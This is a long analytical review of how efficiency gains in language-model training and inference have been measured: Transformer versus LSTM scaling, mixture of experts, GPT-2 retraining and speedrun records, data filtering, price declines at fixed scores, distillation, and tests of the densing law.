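When the results are extended to the 2023 compute budget, the switch from LSTMs to the early Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. Correcting the balance between model size and training text contributes another 3.7-fold, and the improvements that do not depend on scale contribute 2.6-fold, most of it from the assumed 2-fold gain for mixture of experts. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

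Because the gains multiply, dividing the credit fairly requires logarithms. On a log scale, the Transformer contributes 72 percent of the total gain and the corrected balance 16 percent, so improvements that grow with compute make up 88 percent. All the other changes combined contribute the remaining 12 percent. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, but it leaves out better data and better tokenization. The researchers roughly estimate those gains at 3-fold and 1.6-fold, which would close most of the difference if they multiplied in full.

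This account implies that developers progressed at very different rates. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have brought just a 20-fold gain over the whole period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would bring in ten years. A company that kept increasing its compute gained thousands-fold from the same algorithms.

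Even for a single company, the rate of progress depends on the model it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but containing no new ideas. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold, which makes the rate of progress zero.

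This affects the statistical estimates based on past models. Training compute has risen steadily, so later models have benefited more from the Transformer even when they use it in the same way. A formula that assigns the same efficiency to every model from a given year will count that growing benefit as new progress each year. The measured rate can accurately describe leading models and still be a poor guide to how often researchers find something new. Measured against an old baseline, that rate can also continue for years without any improvement on current methods.

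### What fixes the exponent

The LSTM result is surprising because most theories of scaling say the exponent depends on the training data. If those theories are right, a better-designed network would start with a lower error but improve no faster as it grew.

One family of theories is geometric. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat the data as points on a surface with d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways the examples really vary. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function on this surface with flat pieces of width s. Its error at a typical point is proportional to s². The loss grows as the square of this error, so it is proportional to s⁴. Halving s takes 2^d times as many pieces. If the number of pieces is proportional to the number of parameters N, the loss falls as N^(−4/d). More complicated data has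 a higher d, so the loss falls more slowly as N grows.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extend this argument to the amount of training data. They distinguish models limited by how finely they can resolve the data from models limited by random variation between training runs or samples. The exponent depends on the structure of the data only in the first case, where it is again inversely proportional to d.

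Michaud and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2023, in which predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, some needed constantly and most needed rarely, and a model learns the common ones first. If the skill ranked k in frequency is needed in proportion to k^−(1+α), then after a model has learned the n most common skills, the remaining ones together cause an error proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, the error falls as N^−α. The exponent then depends on how quickly skills become rare in the text, not on the network's design. Gundlach's team also counts 2021 work by Jonathan Rosenfeld, one of its members, among the theories in which the data matters most.

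In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted a scaling exponent from measurements of text. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, and a model needs a lot of text to distinguish a weak correlation from chance. If correlation falls with distance n as n^−β, then a model trained on P tokens can detect correlations up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Longer context also makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^−γ. Together, these relationships imply that the error should fall with training text as P^(−γ/(2β)).

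The measured values gave a predicted exponent of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed well with the results of training small Transformers on the same text. The researchers could test the theory only over distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models use contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

The theory assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context the data makes available. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and some other simple methods to fail at this. Networks that succeed would share an exponent set by the text, while the others would improve more slowly. An old LSTM may also fail, because it has to squeeze its context into a fixed memory. This would explain why replacing it changed the exponent while refining the Transformer did not. But the researchers did not test LSTMs, so this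 explanation is a conjecture.

Theory also allows for an influence from the network. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds that, in simple mathematical models of learning, the informative exponents depend on details of both the data and the model. Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2017 study found the same exponent for LSTMs and another type of recurrent network, and a 2022 study of machine translation found little difference among designs, including LSTMs and Transformers. But a 2021 study of speech found that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

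In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the data does not determine the exponents of current models. In their account, error from incomplete training falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Error from limited width falls in inverse proportion to width, because the network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. Error from limited depth falls in inverse proportion to depth, because successive layers average out one another's mistakes. With the best ratio of width to depth and the best balance of model size and training text, total error falls as C^(−1/6).

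That is close to the C^−0.18 implied by the Chinchilla data, and Liu and Gore find that their formula also fits two other families of models. On their account, better data and components change the constants in front of the powers, so their gains stay the same at every scale. This fits the finding that recent refinements shift the Transformer's line without changing its slope. The evidence for the separate effects of width and depth is weaker than the evidence for the effect of training time, and Liu and Gore present the whole scheme as a hypothesis.

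### How far the lines can be extended

The main objection to the 3,360-fold total is that nobody has trained a large LSTM to check it. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying their slope to 2023 models means extending a line across five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope then matter a lot. If the gap between the exponents were 25 percent narrower or wider, the gain would grow about 30-fold or 280-fold from 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP, instead of 90-fold.

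The result is sensitive to a single estimate. The study's first version gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, a figure still in the abstract on the conference page for Gundlach and colleagues. The revision cut that in half, entirely because of a new estimate for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

Two other studies allow a rough check at 10^19 FLOP, where the same exponents give a gain of just under 50-fold instead of 352-fold. Sanderson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the same switch gave a 20-fold to 50-fold gain near that scale, and the 2024 study of past models attributed a gain of about 60-fold to it. These estimates make a large gain at 10^19 FLOP believable, but they provide little evidence about the remaining three orders of magnitude.

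The exponents might also change as training scales up. Liu and Gore suggest that the data does influence the exponent early in training, when a model's predictions are still vague, and that error falls faster later. The Transformers in the small experiments had an exponent of 0.093, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with much larger models, though they also used different text and divided it into tokens differently. If the exponent also rose for large LSTMs, the gap would grow more slowly than the study assumes, but if it rose only for Transformers, the gap would grow faster.

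Tuning is another source of doubt, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues gave both the same effort in their own experiments, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. Settings made a large difference in their test of optimizers. Plain gradient descent was almost unusable in a Transformer when each batch contained more than 128 examples, but with settings recommended by another group it came within a factor of 1.67 of the best alternative.

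The comparison also uses a generic LSTM of the kind available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM performs better than a Transformer trained with the same compute. The newer design needs less compute than attention to pass information along the text, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. The gap measured with the older LSTM therefore reflects its old design and training recipe, and does not show that networks that read one token at a time must scale badly.

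The study also leaves out much of what has made recent models more capable. It measures only how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and it includes no experiments on data. It also excludes reasoning, which Epoch AI has estimated to be worth about a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also says that capabilities kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little. Gains from applying old inventions at a larger scale cannot explain that improvement, but better data could.

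The gains from later training may also depend on scale. In reinforcement learning, a model too weak to produce any correct answers has nothing to learn from. Forethought thinks the method probably works much better in larger models, but knows of no experiment that measures its compute-equivalent gain at different scales.

### Mixture of experts

The most direct challenge to the study's list of ordinary, scale-independent improvements concerns mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts model divides its tokens among alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. Adding experts lets the model hold more knowledge without more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not train such models, because the technique is hard to get working at very small sizes. They drew their 2-fold figure, an upper estimate, from earlier papers, several of which did not compare each design at its best use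 of the budget.

For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. They first found good learning rates, batch sizes and balances between model size and amount of training text, both for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Then they increased the number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the arithmetic per token fixed. Error fell steadily as the share of active experts shrank, and was lowest when only 0.8 percent were active. The mixture-of-experts models also saved more computation relative to dense models as the amount of training computation grew.

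Tian and colleagues used these experiments, which ran up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, to predict a gain of more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP. They tested the prediction with two larger models, a sparse one with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense one with 6.1 billion. After training on a trillion tokens each, the sparse model had a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, using about a seventh of the compute.

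This is stronger evidence than the LSTM extrapolation, because the researchers extrapolated across less than two orders of magnitude and checked the result at the end of that range. But the check confirms the size of the gain at only one scale, and the evidence that the gain grows with scale still comes from the smaller runs. Both models also trained on far more text per parameter than would be best for their compute budget, as is common in industry, so the 7-fold saving may not hold against the most efficient dense model.

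Other results vary. Forethought cites a study of models with many small experts that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, which also grew with scale. But an influential 2022 study concluded that mixture of experts is more efficient only up to a certain model size. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the 2022 study kept the training data fixed as the models grew, which may have held back the larger ones.

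Liu and Gore expect, on theoretical grounds, that mixture of experts changes the scaling law's constants but not its exponents, which would make the gain independent of scale. Measurements by Tian and colleagues suggest that the gain does depend on scale, at least over the range they covered.

Replacing the 2-fold assumption with a 7-fold gain that grows with scale would raise the total at the 2023 budget from 3,360-fold to nearly 12,000-fold, and the share that depends on scale from 88 to 97 percent. These higher figures would overstate what developers had achieved by 2023 because some of the better designs came later, which is why Gundlach and colleagues exclude them. Still, the calculation suggests that the study underestimates how much recent progress depends on large budgets.

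Small experiments also reveal less when a method's gains change with scale. A method that scales well may look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the method it could replace. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. Filtering the training text may be an example. Forethought points to a paper that found filtering helped when compute was limited but hurt when there was enough to learn from all the text.

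## Retraining GPT-2 cheaply, and the part played by better data

Another way to measure progress is to find out how little it now costs to train a model as good as an old one. GPT-2 suits this well because it is small enough for hobbyists to retrain, and they publish the details. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, maintains nanochat, a free program for training small language models. In January 2026 he used it to train a model that beat GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 benchmarks. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that the run took about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for about $24 an hour, so it cost $73. Karpathy estimates that training the original GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, based on 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices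 at a list price of $8 an hour each. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. He took the length of the 2019 run from a Reddit thread and a page describing the model.

The cost has kept falling. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists a time of 1.80 hours on March 9, and RepoPilot, a site that summarizes software projects, lists 1.65 hours on March 14. At the same rental price, 1.65 hours costs about $40, nearly 1,100 times less than in 2019. The individual improvements are less certain than the total because CORE scores vary between runs. When Karpathy repeated one run seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, on both sides of GPT-2's 0.2565.

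### Where the 600-fold saving came from

Steven Byrnes disputes the high estimates of software progress, and in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he checks his view against nanochat. He splits the saving into four factors that multiply to 600.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's general trend of 30 percent more computation per dollar each year |
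| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Byrnes's judgment, drawing on published experiments |
| Engineering that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 | Byrnes's judgment |
| Better data | 8 | Byrnes's judgment |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, and that trend covers chips in general. Byrnes offers the other three as numbers that would fit, and says he did not check them in detail.

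In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, lead author on the single-component experiments, divides each chip's peak speed by its rental price and puts the hardware gain at about 11-fold. But the peak he uses for the H100 is one Nvidia advertises for special cases, such as 8-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit precision of Karpathy's January run, the peak is half as high and the gain drops to 5.5-fold, close to Byrnes's 6.

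The January run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, according to nanochat's log. If GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, it used about 9 × 10^20 FLOP by the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 21 times as much. Most of that difference is because the new model trained on only 8.8 billion tokens. Algorithms and data together would then account for a factor of 21, about half of Byrnes's 40, and engineering for a factor of nearly 5, about twice his figure. But OpenAI never reported how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and Gundlach thinks the total could be three times higher or lower, a range wide enough to include Byrnes's 40.

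Counting operations cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because both let a model reach the same score with fewer operations. Separating them requires changing the data and leaving everything else alone. Karpathy had trained on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection of web pages, and had tried three other collections that each made the results worse. In March 2026 he switched to Nvidia's ClimbMix, and the training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. This was the largest saving from any single step in the log, but it was not a pure test of the data because he also changed the number of layers in the model. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic had saved 4 percent, and a set of changes that an AI system found without human help later saved 11 percent.

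### The NanoGPT speed contest

The public modded-nanogpt contest holds the dataset fixed, so its results show what can be achieved without better data. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its loss on unseen text reaches 3.28. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 27. The target matches the loss of Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to train. Entries may use at most about 124 million parameters per token, like the original GPT-2 model.

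METR (2026) classified every record and found that 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026, cutting the training time to 86 seconds, a 31-fold improvement. Three Yale students lowered it to 81.2 seconds in May. Wang (2026) reported that in June an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, bringing the total improvement to 35-fold.

The 31-fold gain took under two years, a rate of more than sixfold a year, but Gundlach spreads it over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. He reasons that the contest began from roughly the methods of 2019. METR's classification of the techniques supports him. Those that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold gain, those they adapted 3.0-fold, and those they invented 1.6-fold. In nearly all of the first 20 records, contestants were catching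 up on methods that other researchers had already published.

The rate Gundlach derives from the contest almost equals the 1.58-fold a year that his team's earlier experiments imply for small models. The match is partly a coincidence, because the earlier figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to Transformers, which the contest leaves out. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the contest's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments only 2.85-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the contest's tricks would not work in larger models, that entrants have tuned their programs to this one target, and that his experiments missed some inventions.

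Training can also get faster without using fewer operations, for instance when chips spend less time waiting for data. Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that such gains contributed only about 1.1-fold over the whole contest. But the starting program was already well engineered. To estimate earlier engineering gains, he compares GPT-2's original cost with the $672 that Karpathy spent on a replication in 2024. After allowing for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, he attributes the remaining factor of a little over 2 to engineering, but warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four. Estimates of the full gain since 2019 differ widely because of this uncertainty about engineering. According to METR, Parker Whitfill puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707-fold, including engineering, while Gundlach puts the cost reduction at about 75-fold.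 Both estimate a gain of 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year when they count operations alone.

Some of the contest's lessons apply only to models of one size. The Yale students' account, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), by djdumpling, describes a couple of dozen attempts, most of which made results worse. Several new optimizers failed because they rely on accumulated statistics that take more than 1,500 training steps to become useful, and the run lasts only about 1,450. The one success was a small correction that removes from attention's output the information the model already has about the current token, with a strength learned separately for each part of the attention layer. It let the students drop 30 steps and saved 0.6 seconds. Methods that would help a large model can therefore fail in the contest, as they can in other small experiments.

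When Karpathy borrowed tricks from the contest for nanochat, some failed to carry over, and he concluded that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer". For example, a batch of half a million tokens was best for his 12-layer model, but a 26-layer one did better with a million. Other methods have worked at much larger scale. Muon, an optimizer first developed in the contest, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach also found that the contest's methods, taken together, help a model of 1.5 billion parameters almost as much as they help the small one.

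Progress has not stopped yet. In July 2026, METR estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each further 1 percent gain takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500, and that the average gain per record has held steady. METR considers the cost estimate highly uncertain.

### How much the learning algorithm itself has improved

Byrnes argues that, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows a 2-fold or 3-fold gain for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2-fold for tricks they did not test.

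He puts everything else into four other categories. The first is inventions that make it practical for a model to read long documents, which he considers very important but cannot quantify. The second is engineering for particular chips, where gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100 percent of the time. The third is better data. The fourth is changes he does not consider efficiency at all, such as training on human ratings, long reasoning before an answer, and the ability to handle images.

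Byrnes wrote all this quickly and calls himself "not remotely an expert" on the subject. His first version put the gain at 3-fold to 5-fold, and he raised it to 10-fold after readers objected. One of them listed 15 innovations in recent Chinese models that the experiments had not covered, and credited Muon alone with a 2-fold gain. Gundlach replied that his study stops in 2023, before those innovations. Another reader rejected the categories themselves. Training on human ratings or on checkable tasks lets a small model match a larger one without that training, and this reader saw no reason to treat that differently from other savings in compute.

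The speed contest is also evidence against Byrnes's limit, since it cut operations nearly 30-fold with the dataset held fixed. But nanochat, which borrows many of the contest's methods, cut operations only about 21-fold in total, including the benefit of better data. If better data accounted for even a 3-fold reduction, 7-fold remains for algorithms and for choosing a better model size and amount of text. These central estimates are within his limit, but the uncertainty about GPT-2's training is large enough that the true figure could exceed it.

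One reader pointed out that Gopher, a model Google DeepMind described in 2021, matches two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of their compute. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage. The reader saw the result as a sign of unpublished improvements in method, but Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about twenty times as much text from books. The published details are compatible with either explanation.

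### Better data, or better use of it

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which he says is vastly better even though the two models' designs and training methods are practically identical. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and much closer to what the benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that other models had generated for training.

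Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write some of this material, including questions, answers and worked reasoning. They order copies of well-known websites where models can practice tasks. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had yearly revenue of about $1 billion, most of it from AI developers as far as he could tell. He compares the result to a child drilled from birth for one exam, who does far better on it than an equally gifted child raised in the jungle but would be worse at surviving in the jungle.

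Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't separate the amount of text from its quality. As a better test, he proposes training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and separately on 2025 data, with the same compute throughout. He would bet heavily that the data matters more than the recipe. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which he considers a real advance in method, though it depends on good tasks.

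Gundlach took the opposite lesson from GPT-2. OpenAI's collection held about 40 gigabytes of text, or about 11 billion tokens, so training on 100 billion tokens meant going through it nine or ten times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites work showing that repetition helps less after about four passes. OpenAI also chose the amount of training badly by the later standard of 20 tokens per parameter, under which the largest GPT-2 needed about 30 billion tokens and the smallest about 2.5 billion. Gundlach thinks OpenAI may have trained every size on the same 100 billion.

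That would explain a pattern in Karpathy's replications. With fresh text from FineWeb-Edu, his copy of the largest GPT-2 matched the original's HellaSwag score on less than a third of the tokens, and his copy of the smallest did so on less than a tenth. Better text alone would not obviously explain why the small model gained three times as much. Gundlach estimates that better text, in equal amounts, gave only a 2-fold to 4-fold gain, while better text and better use of it together gave 10-fold or more at some scales. Multiplying the contest's gains by 10 gives about 300-fold since 2019, or 2.2-fold a year.

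These numbers depend on guesses about GPT-2's training and on a single benchmark, which FineWeb-Edu may happen to resemble. They also cover a different period from Millidge's. GPT-2 came out before developers were buying expert answers on a large scale, so retraining it can show how wasteful OpenAI's methods were in 2019 but does little to explain why Qwen3 beats Llama 2. Gundlach accepts much of Millidge's argument as it applies to specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

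### Filtering helps less as compute grows

Filtering is the best-studied way to improve training data. A program discards web pages that look like spam, gibberish or poor writing, and often keeps only a few percent of the text. Models trained on the remaining text usually perform better. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on random samples of the same web collections.

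Mohri and colleagues studied training with plentiful compute and scarce text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models of many sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text for as long as it helped. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the full sample eventually gave better results than any filtered version.

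Large models could learn even from damaged text. Adding pages with shuffled words improved a 330-million-parameter model's results after enough training. The researchers suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still places "France" near "Paris", and that a large model can keep shuffled text from interfering with what it learns from normal text. They expect false statements to do more harm, but in a small check of Common Crawl, pages that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

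The amount of compute needed before filtering stops helping grows quickly with the amount of text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text gave better results after one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict a crossover near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest known training run. That prediction extends their results by roughly nine orders of magnitude, so when anyone might reach the crossover is very uncertain. The evidence that the crossover rises with the amount of text is stronger, because the trend held across the sizes they tested. Filtering therefore helps most when developers have far more text than they have the compute to train on, as even the largest companies do today. The experiments do not cover text written by experts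 or by other models.

### Efficiency or extra input

Whether better data makes models more efficient at intelligence depends on what one wants efficiency for. A developer who wants a given ability for less compute need not care whether the saving came from the optimizer or the text. Algorithms also produced much of the improvement in data. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that a program selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, since there were too many for people to read. Another cited AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its own algorithm generated all of its training data, so it would be odd to credit the data rather than the algorithm.

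The opposing view is that better data does not make a model a better learner. If a 2025 model would learn no more than a 2022 model from the same data, its developer has improved only the data. Millidge leans this way. He compares paying experts for training data on one skill after another to building the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into programs by hand. He takes this need for experts as a sign that current models lack something essential to general intelligence.

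Both answers are reasonable, but they fit different kinds of data work. Avoiding needless repetition and choosing the right amount of text are improvements in method, because they cost nothing extra and anyone can apply the same rules to the next model. Getting a thousand worked answers from physicians is closer to a purchase. Those answers may greatly reduce the compute needed to pass a medical test, but they do little to improve a model's answers about tax law, and a developer who wants that too has to hire accountants.

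## What it costs to run a model of fixed ability

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Customers therefore notice efficiency gains mainly as lower prices for answers of the same quality. Prices are easier to study than training compute because sellers publish them. But prices also depend on profit margins and chip costs, so better models explain only part of any drop.

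### Prices at a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest price per token that any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, then multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark to get the cost of the whole test. Price per token alone can mislead, because a reasoning model may be cheap per token but use far more tokens. Accounting for token use is one reason they found smaller price falls than an earlier Epoch AI study, which put the fall at 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

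They fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches differences between scores near 0 or 100 percent. β₂ gives the yearly change in price among models with the same score. The researchers kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. For repairs to real software, they estimated a 4.7-fold yearly fall, but with only 13 data points they could not rule out a rise in price.

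The researchers repeated the analysis with open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Anyone with enough chips can run these models, so providers cannot charge much more than the chips cost. The price of open models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on mathematics. Adjusting for cheaper hardware lowered these rates to 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which the researchers round to 3-fold.

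The paper's hardware adjustment contains a small error. It multiplies by 0.7, as if the cost of computation fell 30 percent a year, but the Epoch AI figure the paper cites is a 30 percent yearly rise in the computation a dollar buys, which lowers the cost by 23 percent. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold, well inside the published 90 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold for the science questions.

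The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the price on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, which cheaper hardware alone would explain. They think many developers were aiming at other goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the threefold rate describes the best-value models, not the typical one. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with the 3.1-fold gain in correct answers per watt that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured from better models. That gain took two years, so it is about 1.8-fold a year.

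Forecasters still rely on the threefold rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives it half the weight in a combined estimate of efficiency progress. The rate is close to the one for pretraining, and the paper treats this as agreement between two kinds of measurement. But running costs can fall for reasons that do not make a leading model cheaper to train.

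Most of the newer price data come from the companies that sell the models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra, which was already available in early September, by 5.2 points on a test of professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its price per token by only 20 percent, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens. It also reported that a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, outscored GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. These costs fell much faster than threefold a year, but OpenAI chose the comparisons and wrote the test of everyday tasks.

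### Distillation

Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress, along with everything else except hardware and competition. Distillation starts with a large trained model, the teacher. The developer gives the teacher many prompts and records its answers or, with full access to the model, the probability it assigns to every possible next token. If a program can check the answers, the developer throws out the wrong ones. The developer then trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the rest.

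The student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text. At each position, a web page shows only the word its writer chose, while the teacher's probabilities also indicate which other words would have fit and how well. The teacher's written solutions can also include steps that human writers usually skip.

Producing these lessons takes little compute compared with training the teacher. Suppose the teacher has 200 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Writing 10 billion tokens of lessons, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/6,000 as much. A developer who finishes a better large model can therefore produce better lessons almost immediately, and use them to improve small models without changing their size or design. Competitors can do the same if they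 can buy the teacher's answers.

### If the largest models stopped growing

Some of the fall in running costs comes from distillation, which depends on money developers already spent training large teacher models. Customers still save money, but these savings are weak evidence that anyone has found a more efficient way for models to learn. This part of the fall might not continue without more large training runs.

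If developers stopped enlarging their biggest models today, small models would probably keep improving for a while, because developers can still make large gains by training them on the outputs of existing large models. The price of the highest level of ability would fall quickly at first, then more slowly as small models approached the ability of the large ones or the limits of their own size. After that, only cheaper chips and better methods would lower the price.

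Nobody has tested how prices would change if the frontier stood still, but prices at different levels of ability offer a hint. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. The best models passed the lowest level long ago, so the price trend there may resemble what would happen some time after the frontier stopped moving. Dividing 1.7 by the hardware gain of 1.3 leaves only about 1.3-fold a year for everything else. However, prices for weak models may also have fallen slowly because few customers want them, or because some of the costs of running a service do not shrink with the model.

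Progress does not depend on growth alone, though, since capabilities kept improving in the year when training compute grew little. The share of the price decline that comes from distillation is unknown. If distillation from ever larger teacher models accounted for half of a 3.5-fold yearly fall on a log scale, prices would fall about 1.9-fold a year without it.

### Ability per parameter

A model's running cost depends heavily on its size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a group at Tsinghua University, estimates how quickly small models are catching up with large ones. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open base models, the highest density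 doubled about every 3.3 months, a 12-fold increase per year, according to a summary of the result in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026).

This rate overstates the gain in efficiency because density doesn't account for the amount of training. By the scaling law, the long training of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would raise its density roughly fourfold without any new method. The Tsinghua group also acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability, so its results depend on common benchmarks.

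Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that people who take the densing law to mean that size no longer matters are confusing skills with facts. A model can learn a general method for addition and apply it to numbers it has never seen, but it cannot work out the year a provincial museum opened. Even if it knows that the museum opened after 1500, about 500 years remain, and picking the right one takes about 9 bits of information. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of obscure facts it knows sets a minimum on its size.

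Li wrote a test of 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some ask when an institution opened. Others ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one item connected with their work, such as a paper or a co-author, so a lucky guess at the field earns only half credit. Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 91 percent of the variation in scores.

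Li checked whether newer models score higher on factual knowledge than older models of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so Li could not distinguish the trend from zero.

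These results firmly rule out the densing law for obscure facts, but they do not establish that recall per parameter has stayed flat. In terms of parameters, the central estimate is a gain of about 1.3-fold a year, with an interval from a slight decline to a 1.8-fold gain. The information limit does not imply a flat trend either, because a model that wastes part of its storage could be trained to use it better.

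The design of the test may also hide some improvement. Li dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not, which builds some of the link between size and recall into the test. A model that refuses to answer also scores no better than one that does not know the answer. The method estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 has 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. If newer open models also refuse more often, the test would understate any improvement in their recall.

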